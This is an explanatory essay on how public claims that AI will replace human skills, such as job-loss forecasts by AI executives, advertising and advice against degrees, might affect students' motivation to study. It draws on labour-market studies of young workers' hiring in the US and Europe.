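# Claims that AI will make human skills unnecessary, and their effect on students' motivation to learn

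## The claims and how they could affect study

Claims that artificial intelligence (AI) will make human skills unnecessary come from AI companies, investors and commentators. Some reach students as direct advice to avoid programming, law, medicine or college altogether. Asked about AI catastrophe in a September 2026 podcast interview, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued that talk of doom could scare young people away from college by persuading them that they would find no jobs afterwards (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

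Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, forecast heavy losses of office jobs in May 2025 and defended giving such warnings. He said that workers are already "a little bit better off" if someone manages to warn them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Huang thinks these forecasts frighten people out of acquiring skills they will need, while Amodei thinks they give people time to prepare. Finding out whether the forecasts come true will not settle this disagreement, because a correct forecast can still put someone off learning something useful, and a wrong one may not change a confident student's habits.

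### Five steps from message to behaviour

A statement about AI can reduce learning only by way of several intermediate changes:

1. Someone publishes a message about what AI will do.
2. A student hears the message and believes it.
3. The student changes their estimate of the reward that a skill will bring.
4. The student's wish to study changes.
5. The student's behaviour changes.

Any of these can fail to happen, and the message can also change before it reaches the student. Fortune (2026) summarised Amodei's forecast as saying that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office work within years. Three months later, in the same magazine, Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, gave the figure as 50% of white-collar jobs, without mentioning entry level. The difference matters a good deal to a student, because the original forecast is bad news only about the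 first job after graduation, while the shortened version suggests that half the jobs in the whole profession could disappear.

A person can also believe that automation is coming and still expect much the same pay. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes a survey experiment with German tax-advisory firms. Firms in the treatment group changed their beliefs about which tasks AI would take over and, as a result, expected higher revenue and profit. They barely changed the wages they expected to pay, but they became more likely to plan spending on digital skills and AI-related training. Students may well react differently, because they know far less than employers about salaries in the trade.

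There is another gap between wanting to study and actually studying. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) examines how 13 engineering students in an introductory programming course described their motivation. Nearly all of them preferred to learn through effort, yet some used AI in ways they thought undermined their learning. Having an AI tool at hand made hours of independent work harder to justify. The study did not test job forecasts, but it shows that behaviour can change while the wish to learn stays much the same, at least in one small class.

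Fewer students remain at each step between hearing a forecast and studying less. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 students hear a forecast and 40 believe it. Of those 40, 20 conclude that their own subject will pay less, 10 want to study less, and five do. A survey of a few hundred students could easily miss an effect of that size, though across a national university system it would involve a great many people. A poll in which students say they worry about AI is also weak evidence about learning, because it tests only whether they believe the forecast, not whether they expect lower pay, want to study less, or actually do.

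Expectations about AI could also increase students' motivation. A student who expects AI to make a skill more valuable, or who expects fiercer competition for fewer jobs, has a reason to work harder.

### Four kinds of statement

Critics of the AI industry apply the word "marketing" to statements that have different audiences and would lead a student to different conclusions.

Some of these claims are advertising meant to win customers. The start-up Artisan, which sells AI agents for sales work, spent $2 million on billboards in San Francisco and New York that read "Stop hiring humans", according to *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* by its chief executive, Carmichael-Jack (2026). Artisan retired the slogan in August 2026. Carmichael-Jack had told a reporter that the slogan was mostly for attention, and the company, which then employed 35 people, was looking for 22 more, some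 of them in sales, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. Artisan sells to employers, but students could also see the billboards.

Other advertisements are aimed directly at students. The company Companion promised that its tool Einstein AI would log in to a university's online learning system and complete coursework while the student slept, as Times Higher Education reported in *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*. Companion withdrew the tool on 26 February 2026 after an online backlash. A promise to do a student's homework is not a prediction about jobs, so a student could accept the offer while fully expecting the skill to be valuable at work.

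Forecasts of job loss are predictions of how much work AI will take over and roughly when. Amodei's is the best known. Besides the entry-level figure, he has also spoken of unemployment of 10–20%, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Students who changed course in the meantime cannot reverse that decision as easily as a forecaster can withdraw a forecast.

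Some speakers go further and advise against particular studies. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, once said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026), Huang now cites that advice as a prediction that proved wrong. Such advice gives listeners a conclusion they would otherwise have to reach themselves, since someone who hears only that AI will read scans well must still work out what that means for a career in radiology.

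People who warn governments about AI ask for a law, a tax or an inspector. Hong noted in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026) that Amodei has proposed independent evaluators to check AI companies against common safety standards. School-leavers can do nothing about such proposals, but Amodei's statements about mass unemployment, though intended for legislators, reach them too, usually without the proposed policy. These statements are often also forecasts of job loss.

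Everyone accepts that product advertising is marketing, but people disagree about whether the industry's warnings are too. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argues that they are in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, writing that "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch." Huang has said that people who predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and critics of job forecasts could easily say the same about those. Amodei rejects the charge. According to The News International, he told Bloomberg that he discusses remedies in every interview, from tax policy to new kinds of work, and that three-second clips on social media make the warnings look like a stunt.

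According to Lichtenberg (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic relies on fear of job loss to sell its product, because it would be odd for a company doing that to say so publicly. McCrory and Amodei can both be right, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was talking about the next few years.

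There are commercial interests on every side of this argument. An AI developer gains if employers believe its product can replace staff. Nvidia, which sells the chips the industry runs on, gains if the public stays calm while the industry keeps building. Ma observed that Amodei and Altman both softened their language about jobs as their companies prepared to go public. If a commercial motive can explain alarm one year and reassurance the next, it does little to show which statements are sincere. "Automation forecast" is a more neutral term for any public statement that AI will do some kind of work by some date, whether it is meant as a warning, a prediction or an advertisement. The author's motive affects a student's learning mainly by changing whether the student believes the forecast, since a student who takes it for a sales pitch has reason to discount it.

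### What a skill is worth

Economists start from the idea of human capital when they describe the reward a student expects from learning. Human capital is knowledge and skill that people spend time or money to acquire and that benefits them later. Someone who gives up evenings and pays fees to learn to drive a lorry, for example, builds human capital that a haulage firm will pay for.

The return to education is the extra lifetime earnings that a given amount of study brings. Suppose a one-year bookkeeping course raises a clerk's pay by $2,000 a year, and the clerk then works for 30 years. The return is $60,000, and the course makes financial sense if fees and the lost year's wages come to less than that. (A more careful calculation would count distant earnings for less than early ones.) The clerk has to guess the return before starting the course, and an automation forecast can change that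 guess. If the clerk believes that software will take over all bookkeeping ten years after the course ends, the expected return falls to $20,000. The course may then no longer cover its cost, even though its content and the clerk's ability to pass it haven't changed.

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a letting agent's job has ten tasks and AI could do four of them, such as writing listings, answering enquiries, arranging viewings and drafting contracts, the job's exposure is 40%. This figure does not measure the chance of losing the job, though people often read it that way. The agency might dismiss agents or take on more properties with the agents it has. US unemployment has risen since 2023 mostly in the sectors with the least exposure to AI, according to Stanford researchers whose findings Axios reported in May 2026.

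Whether exposure hurts depends on whether AI substitutes for a skill, which lowers the skill's value, or complements it, which raises that value. Satellite navigation substituted for taxi drivers' memory of the streets, because a newcomer using it could find the way about as well as an experienced driver. The spreadsheet complemented accountants' judgement about budgets, because it did the arithmetic in seconds, so an accountant who knew which plans were worth comparing could compare dozens.

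Amodei has used both ideas. For most of 2025 he spoke of jobs disappearing as AI substituted for workers. In May 2026, as Fortune reported, he turned to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, total consumption of it may rise. The standard example is coal in the age of the steam engine, but the same can happen with skilled work. If AI does 90% of the work on every legal contract and a lawyer does the rest, one lawyer can handle ten times as many contracts. If clients want no more contracts than before, firms need only a tenth of their lawyers. If lower prices lead clients to order fifteen times as many, firms need 50% more lawyers than before. Two students can therefore accept the same claim about what AI will be able to do and reach opposite conclusions about a law degree, because they make different guesses about how much legal work clients would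 buy at lower prices.

### Whether to study, what to study and how hard

A change in expected reward can affect whether people study, what they study, and how much time and attention they give it. Public arguments tend to shift from one of these effects to another. Huang's remark in September was about going to college. In May he had worried publicly about convincing young graduates "to not be software engineers" just when the United States might need more of them than ever, as Ma reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (2026). That earlier worry was about the choice of a field by people who had already been through college. Huang did not claim in either remark that students who stay on their course will work less.

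A forecast that AI will soon write most software could lead one computer science student to change subjects and another to study less. The first transfers to mechanical engineering because she expects to benefit more from her effort there. She still studies 35 hours a week and learns as much as before. Her classmate stays in computer science but cuts his study to 15 hours a week because he no longer sees the point. Enrolment figures would show her transfer but not his loss of interest.

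College attendance figures can be misleading in a similar way. A school-leaver who turns down a place to study law and becomes an apprentice electrician still faces several years of training and exams. University enrolment falls by one, but the total amount of learning may not have fallen.

Universities record who enrols and in which subject, so researchers can follow those decisions from year to year. No comparable record of effort exists, so researchers have to ask students about their hours, watch them work or infer effort from results. AI tools have made results a worse guide, because a student can now hand in good work without having done it. A student who does this may have lost faith in the value of the skill, but may equally well plan to become a programmer, expect the job to pay, and have started the assignment too late.

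## What AI developers and commentators have said

At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the best-known advice against learning a particular skill. He said that for 10 or 15 years, almost everyone on a stage like that one had called it vital for children to learn computer science. The HR Observer's *Jensen Huang on AI* reported that he took the opposite view. He said companies such as Nvidia would build computers "that nobody has to program", because people would instruct them in ordinary language. Thubron's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's message to kids* reported that Huang thought people should concentrate on fields such as biology, education, manufacturing and farming.

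Huang gave no date. Two years later, he publicly worried about graduates turning away from software engineering. These views are consistent if he regards programming as one task within an engineer's job, and in 2026 he accused other chief executives of "conflating jobs with tasks", according to The News International. But a parent who heard in 2024 that computer science was no longer vital had little reason to make that distinction.

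Huang was also promoting Nvidia's products in Dubai. Nvidia published his remark about programming on its blog, in an article about why every country should own its AI. In the same article, he told governments that the infrastructure was "not that costly" and praised Nvidia's processors as the only platform available to everybody. His remark also described what the product would do for its buyers.

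Ordinary advertisements are even vaguer. Artisan's "Stop hiring humans" billboards named no occupation or date, so nobody could disprove the claim they implied. In August 2025, Sam Altman said that using OpenAI's new GPT-5 model felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic". A student about to spend five years on a doctorate could easily take this description of a product as a comment on the value of the degree.

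### Advice against degrees

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, told Business Insider that "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD," apparently meaning that researchers would have solved the field's main problems. He thought law and medicine degrees might also be a poor use of time, because they take so long that students could be "throwing away" years of their lives. Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of*, also quoted him as saying that higher education as we know it was "on the verge of becoming obsolete".

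The only timeframe Tarifi gives is the length of the degree. An American law degree takes three years, and medical school takes four, followed by several years of hospital training. For a student who started in autumn 2025, that means 2028 for law, 2029 at the earliest for medicine, and 2030 or 2031 for a doctorate of five or six years. Fortune first published the story on 18 August 2025 and ran it again in February 2026, with the original date at the foot of the page. Readers who missed that date would have placed these deadlines half a year too late.

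Part of Tarifi's case has little to do with AI. He complained that medical schools teach outdated material and rely on memorisation, which is as much a reason to improve the courses as to avoid them. He did suggest studying narrower subjects that combine AI with another field, such as biology. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Fortune that employers were offering his doctoral students ever larger salaries. One student with no professional experience had left for a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Employers were still paying for the training Tarifi advised against, though their offers in 2025 don't show what it will be worth in 2031.

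By August 2026, some technology leaders were questioning college as a whole. *Tech's new pitch for college* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, and the investor Peter Thiel were challenging the four-year degree as the default route for elite talent. Some of them were building alternatives. They set no deadline for change, and their argument didn't depend on any particular view of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had already made a similar case on a podcast, citing student debt and jobs that don't require a degree.

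David Deming, an economist and dean at Harvard, replied that a company gains by training people "to do things their way" and has little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. Economists call these two kinds of skill specific and general human capital. Knowing one firm's internal software, for example, is worth little to a trainee who is laid off. Statistics is useful to other employers too, so the first employer may not want to pay for a trainee to learn it. If automation makes individual jobs less secure, general skills become more valuable as insurance. Deming's objection is therefore stronger if the forecasts about AI are right, provided AI does not also take over the general skills.

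### Forecasts with deadlines

In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, meaning by May 2026 at the earliest and May 2030 at the latest. The fields he considered at risk included technology, finance, law and consulting.

Amodei again gave a range of one to five years in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, according to Fortune (2026). Counted from that statement, the window closes in January 2031, eight months after the original one. If Amodei repeats the same range every year, the deadline will keep moving, so the fair test is to judge each statement by its own date.

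Amodei also wrote in the essay that if progress continued at its exponential rate, AI would be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. Axios quoted him as saying that continued progress was likely but not certain. The forecast is about AI's abilities, and employers might take years to act on those abilities once they exist.

Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more confident about a decline but less specific about its size. According to Fortune (2025), he described a drop in the number of white-collar workers over two to five years as something "we're almost guaranteed to get", even if AI progress stalled. A fall of 1% would be enough to make this forecast correct. Amodei named a large number but gave no probability, saying only that it "could" happen, so his claim wouldn't be proved false if the losses never happened.

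Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest timeline. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quoted him as saying that within 12 to 18 months, AI would fully automate most tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. Satya Nadella, his superior at Microsoft, expected AI to take over existing tasks while new and more demanding ones appeared.

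| Speaker and date | What the speaker said | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, February 2024 | Nobody will have to program a computer | No date |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will "probably" have AI that writes code like a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and bring 10–20% unemployment | May 2026 to May 2030 |
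| Douglas, reported June 2025 | The number of white-collar workers will drop | June 2027 to June 2030 |
| Tarifi, August 2025 | AI will catch up with doctorates and with law and medical degrees before students finish | About 2028 to 2031, depending on the degree |
| Amodei, January 2026 | The entry-level forecast again | January 2027 to January 2031 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks done at a computer | February to August 2027 |
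| Musk, Karp and Thiel, reported August 2026 | A four-year degree should not be the default | No date |

Only two of these predictions have reached the period they cover. Zuckerberg's period ended with 2025, and whether he was right depends on what counts as a mid-level engineer. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies, but engineers also decide what to build and are responsible for it when it breaks. The period for Amodei's own prediction began in May 2026, when US unemployment was still a little above 4%, and has more than three years left.

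The dates matter because students have to choose what to study before they know whether the forecasts are right. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will know how Suleyman's forecast turned out before their second year, and can still change subject. Amodei's original window closes at about the time they graduate, so they will have paid for the whole degree before they know whether he was right.

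### How the forecasts grew in the retelling

Several outlets overstated these claims. Ma dropped "entry-level" from Amodei's forecast, and Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, wrote that Amodei had predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. The News International reported that Huang dismissed as "ridiculous" the idea that AI would eliminate half of all jobs, which Amodei had not forecast either.

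In a hypothetical country where 50 of every 100 jobs are white-collar and ten of those are entry-level, Amodei's original forecast puts five jobs at risk. Without the words "entry-level", it puts 25 at risk, and either of the other two versions raises the number to 50. Losing even 25 jobs, with nothing to replace them, would push unemployment above the 10–20% that Amodei gave in the same forecast. A careful reader could notice the mismatch, but a teenager who sees only a headline has no second figure to compare.

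Suleyman's forecast was exaggerated in the same way within days. He had said AI would automate most tasks, but the headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, said it would automate all white-collar work. Angelo quoted Suleyman correctly further down, but also wrote that law and business graduates would be "out of luck" in 18 months, which Suleyman had not said. If AI takes over 12 of an accountant's 20 tasks, Suleyman's forecast has come true, but the accountant may still be employed to do the other eight. The same article mentioned that Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, did predict that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States. Readers who remember several such warnings could easily attribute Farley's to Amodei.

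### What the forecasters took back in 2026

In May and June 2026 newspapers began to describe a retreat. The chief executives had withdrawn quite different things.

In May, Altman admitted that he had been wrong about how soon AI would affect entry-level jobs. He said in an interview for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that his "intuitions were just off", according to Mousicos. Altman said that the industry had been roughly right about what AI would be able to do but badly wrong about its social and economic effects, according to 凤凰网's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story. He later told CNBC that the companies he knew to be adopting AI most aggressively were also the ones hiring most. None of this rules out heavy job losses later. For a student deciding whether to learn accounting, Altman's comments suggest that capable AI does not replace office workers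 as quickly as he once thought.

Suleyman said in a June podcast that he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete their tasks and did not expect it to replace their roles altogether. Mousicos, who reported the remark, called it a clarification. It did clarify Suleyman's position on jobs, since in February he had spoken only of tasks. It is harder to reconcile with the words "fully automated", because a lawyer who gets help drafting a contract still takes part in the drafting. Mousicos mentioned no new deadline, so August 2027 remains the latest date for the original claim.

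Amodei retracted the least, although Mousicos counted him among those who had reversed course. In May he changed his emphasis. On stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he brought up the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper work can attract more customers. He immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining an economy this way could bring "weird behaviors" and a "big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, pointed out that this growth in demand would take time. Customers have to discover that legal advice has become cheap, and firms have to decide to expand, while a graduate whose first job has vanished needs to pay rent now. Lichtenberg also noted that growth in legal work could enrich a firm's partners while leaving no document review for its newest associates.

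In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had warned about jobs so that governments and companies could adapt, and that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". He still saw "a decent possibility" that AI would cause large and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts, and wrote that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI broadly reproduces human thinking. In a footnote he added that the usual ways in which labour markets recover might not keep up with the pace of change. The News International reported that he repeated his original figures in an ABC News interview around the same time. He is the only one of the three men whose figures did not change after the supposed retreat.

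Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework alongside the essay, including scenarios in which unemployment is about 5% and about 10%. At 5%, it wrote, AI could be "steadily compressing the value of skills that workers spent years acquiring", even though the headline figures would look normal. At 10%, the usual route from education to a career would become unreliable and, for many people, closed. Anthropic presented these as situations to prepare for, did not say how likely they were, and acknowledged that it could not confidently forecast AI's abilities even a few years ahead. Neither scenario would reassure a school-leaver, but Anthropic was more open about uncertainty than most of the interviewees.

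In his essay, Amodei also gave a reason to learn that does not depend on wages. He noted that people still devote their lives to chess and Go, and others admire them for it, although machines play both games better. He was optimistic that people could lead purposeful lives even if AI surpassed them at everything. This part of his message is much less well known than the 50% figure.

The consultancy EY-Parthenon found that the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to bring major layoffs fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026, according to 凤凰网. Meta had begun laying off 8,000 employees in May, but Zuckerberg argued that there should in theory be more jobs in future if companies made people productive faster than they automated their work.

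### The dispute over motive

People have suspected AI companies of exaggerating for profit for as long as the companies have made these forecasts. Axios called it ironic that Amodei gave his May 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's latest models. A forecast that AI will do half the work of junior staff attracts customers and gives investors a reason to pay more for shares in the company selling it. Ma observed that Amodei and Altman softened their language before listing their companies, which fits this account because a company that wants the general public to buy its shares has more reason to sound reassuring. Lichtenberg offered two other explanations for Amodei's change of tone. Amodei may have learned something new, or talk of a bloodbath may have become too politically damaging for a company dealing with regulators and a lawsuit against the Pentagon.

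Another accusation, made in the headline of the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon*, is that Amodei's doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition. Strict safety rules can favour a large company that can afford lawyers and auditors, but the testing Amodei proposed in June would apply only to models above a certain threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers. The testing also has little to do with jobs. His proposals on employment include paying part of the lost wages of people who move to worse-paid work, and supporting those who cannot find work through a tax on "relevant companies", which would cost Anthropic money.

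Huang alleged "ulterior reasons" behind predictions of the end of the world. He said he did not know what the motives were, but offered some guesses. According to Hong, he claimed that the people calling for new rules actually wanted relief from existing laws. Scribner reported that he has also suggested some of the alarm is meant to bring business to the cybersecurity industry. Huang has separately objected to the job forecasts, saying that chief executives who make them have a "God complex" and are making it harder for the industry to hire.

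Huang has a commercial interest in reassuring the public, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if frightened voters persuaded governments to slow AI down. In 2024, when he was selling AI to governments, he told parents that programming was no longer necessary. In 2026, when public fear threatened the industry's growth, he told young people not to be scared. Both statements suited Nvidia at the time, though they may still be true.

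David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how technology changes work, doubts that such warnings are good for sales. According to 凤凰网, he suggested that executives may have realised it was bad business to announce that their product would wreck the economy. They may also have noticed that the labour market had not changed as fast as they expected. Autor's remark seems to contradict Olson's view that fear sells, but the two have different audiences in mind, and a chief executive's public warning reaches both. A finance director who wants to cut costs may find it attractive, while employees who would lose their jobs, and who also vote, will not.

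Amodei's defence is that a company should warn people if it builds something dangerous. He told Axios that producers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". In the same interview he suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of an AI company's revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. He said this was obviously not in his economic interest. In June 2026 Anthropic also committed $200 million, though Fortune (2026) initially found few details. The commitment is better evidence of sincerity than the tax proposal, which costs the company nothing unless a legislature adopts it. Neither proves much about a company of Anthropic's size, since both could also win it goodwill.

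### What Anthropic's staff believe

There is little evidence about what people inside AI companies think, and the best comes from Anthropic itself. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and adults across the United States largely the same questions. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were collected in August 2026 and included 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public. The two groups roughly agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

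Over half the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own work. These answers are the most direct evidence on whether the staff are sincere, because it would be odd for them to invent a sales pitch about machines replacing other people and then apply it to themselves in a survey. Their experience may explain part of the difference. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public reported that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

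Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. This similarity suggests that the public is less worried about unemployment than Anthropic's staff because it expects AI to do less, not because it has a different view of how AI affects jobs. If students resemble other adults in this respect, which the survey did not test, a student who comes to believe what AI companies say about AI's capabilities might quickly come to share the companies' worries about jobs.

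The survey is limited as evidence in the dispute because Anthropic designed it, questioned its own employees and published the results. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job there, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to stay optimistic about the product. Colleagues who talk mostly to one another can also sincerely share a mistaken view. The results make it hard to argue that the company as a whole is pretending, but they don't show whether its forecasts are accurate or what Amodei privately believes.

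### Why an interested speaker can still be right

A forecast about AI can be sincere, profitable for the developer who makes it, and correct, though much of the argument assumes that it is either an honest warning or a sales pitch. Evidence that a developer would profit from a forecast does not show whether the developer believes it or whether it will come true.

What a speaker stands to gain affects how much a listener should learn from the speech. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will halve the number of entry-level office jobs. An expert with nothing to sell would warn of this in 80% of cases where it was going to happen and 20% of cases where it was not. Hearing that warning should raise the student's estimate to 63%, or (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). A salesman who would give the same warning whatever the facts gives the student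 no information, so the estimate should stay at 30%.

An AI developer probably falls somewhere between the two, with both expertise and a commercial interest. If a developer would give a warning 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the student's estimate should rise to 39%. A commercial motive is therefore a good reason to give a forecast less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite. A student would be making that mistake by concluding that law must be a safe career because an AI company called it risky. Huang's reassurances should be given less weight for the same reason.

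### The 2026 graduation protests

Some graduates booed remarks about AI at commencement ceremonies in May 2026. Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, told graduates of the University of Central Florida on 8 May that AI was "the next industrial revolution", and they booed. They cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in their lives a few years earlier. The next day, the music executive Scott Borchetta told graduates of Middle Tennessee State University that AI was "rewriting production as we sit here". They booed him too, and he answered, "Deal with it." Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) also described boos at Glendale Community College in Arizona, where the president had blamed an AI system for reading the wrong names as graduates collected their diplomas.

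The largest protest that month came on 15 May at the University of Arizona, where former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt spoke to about 10,000 graduates. He called their fear "that the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating" rational, but urged them to help shape the technology. The graduates jeered repeatedly. At Marquette University in Milwaukee, students had petitioned beforehand against a speaker from the software company Adobe whose job is to promote AI. The university kept him, and some of them booed, according to Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*.

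Students often complained about jobs, but they had other complaints too. Sami Wargo, a Marquette graduate, had applied for around 30 jobs without success and found the choice of speaker "tone deaf" given the threat to her class's prospects. Many of the advertisements asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her courses had banned her from using it. Olivia Malone made a similar point about Arizona, where teachers discouraged students from using AI and penalised those who did, but the university then invited a champion of AI to address them. Both objected at least partly to contradictory instructions from adults, which neither a gloomier nor a more hopeful forecast would have resolved.

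Malone also said the speech "felt like the longest Gemini ad ever", referring to Google's AI model. If many students hear such speeches as advertising, they may discount what the speakers say about the future, but Malone is only one graduate. Other students had concerns beyond work. Maggie Simmons, who was about to graduate from the University of Denver and said she would have joined in the booing, mentioned damage to the planet, harm to Black and minority communities and the lack of regulation. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University, worried about internships and entry-level jobs, but also about AI making billionaires richer.

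The booing at graduation ceremonies is poor evidence of how many students shared the protesters' view. Nobody counted the graduates who stayed silent, and some of the jeering at Arizona had nothing to do with AI, because Schmidt's name appears in files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. (An appearance in the files does not imply wrongdoing.) The protests do show that the message had reached students and that many resented it, but these are only early steps between hearing a forecast and studying less. The protesters had just finished their degrees, and their booing does not show whether anyone had worked less hard along the way. Of the students reporters quoted, Malone was on her way to law school and Simmons was preparing to become a paediatrician, so both were heading into professions that Tarifi had advised young people to avoid.

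## What the labour market shows

People who say that AI has made a skill unnecessary may mean that AI can do the task, that employers are hiring fewer people to do it, or that the skill no longer pays. Any of these can be true without the others. AI can draft a tenancy agreement, but a law firm may still take on as many trainees as before because someone has to check the draft and take responsibility for it. Another firm may take on half as many trainees but pay each one as much as before. Employment data bear on the third step between message and behaviour, because they indicate what a well-informed student could reasonably expect from a skill. They do not measure what students believe or how hard they work.

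By late 2026, AI can do a large share of the tasks in software and office work. It already writes most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei noted in June. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task the leading models complete in half of their attempts has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, if the leading models can manage one-hour tasks in January, their successors can manage 16-hour tasks the following January. Employers' response to these abilities is much harder to measure than the abilities themselves.

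### Young workers in the United States

The best-known study of hiring uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure and measured how employment had changed in each fifth since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

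Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had grown like the rest, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had before, instead of 89. The authors report a gap of 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%.

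The gap arose because firms hired fewer newcomers. Young people already in exposed jobs were leaving or losing them less often than before. Older workers in the same occupations did well, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge that people can write down and teach, and complements knowledge they pick up through practice. New graduates have plenty of the first kind but little of the second. To test part of this idea, the researchers used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not where they mostly use it to learn, check their own work or refine an idea. Universities mainly teach knowledge that can be written down, so a link between such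 knowledge and slower hiring would be worrying for students. The link the researchers found is no longer statistically significant once they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

Adjusting for education also weakens the main result. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by nine points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Which figure is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI does what they learned at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. If the cause is something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the larger figure overstates AI's effect.

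The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but two points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. The 19% gap is therefore a fair warning to someone hoping to join a large financial or consulting firm, but a poor estimate for the whole country.

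### France, Canada, Ireland and Denmark

In *Generative AI*, a post published by the Banque de France on 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, this amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

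Fewer contracts ended too, and the total workforce of firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that of other firms. If a firm with 100 employees goes from hiring and losing ten people a year to hiring and losing seven, it still employs 100 people, and a study of headcount will find no change. But there are three fewer openings for that year's graduates. An Irish government report similarly found that AI had affected the labour market mainly through hiring and entry and much less by displacing existing workers, Gizmodo reported.

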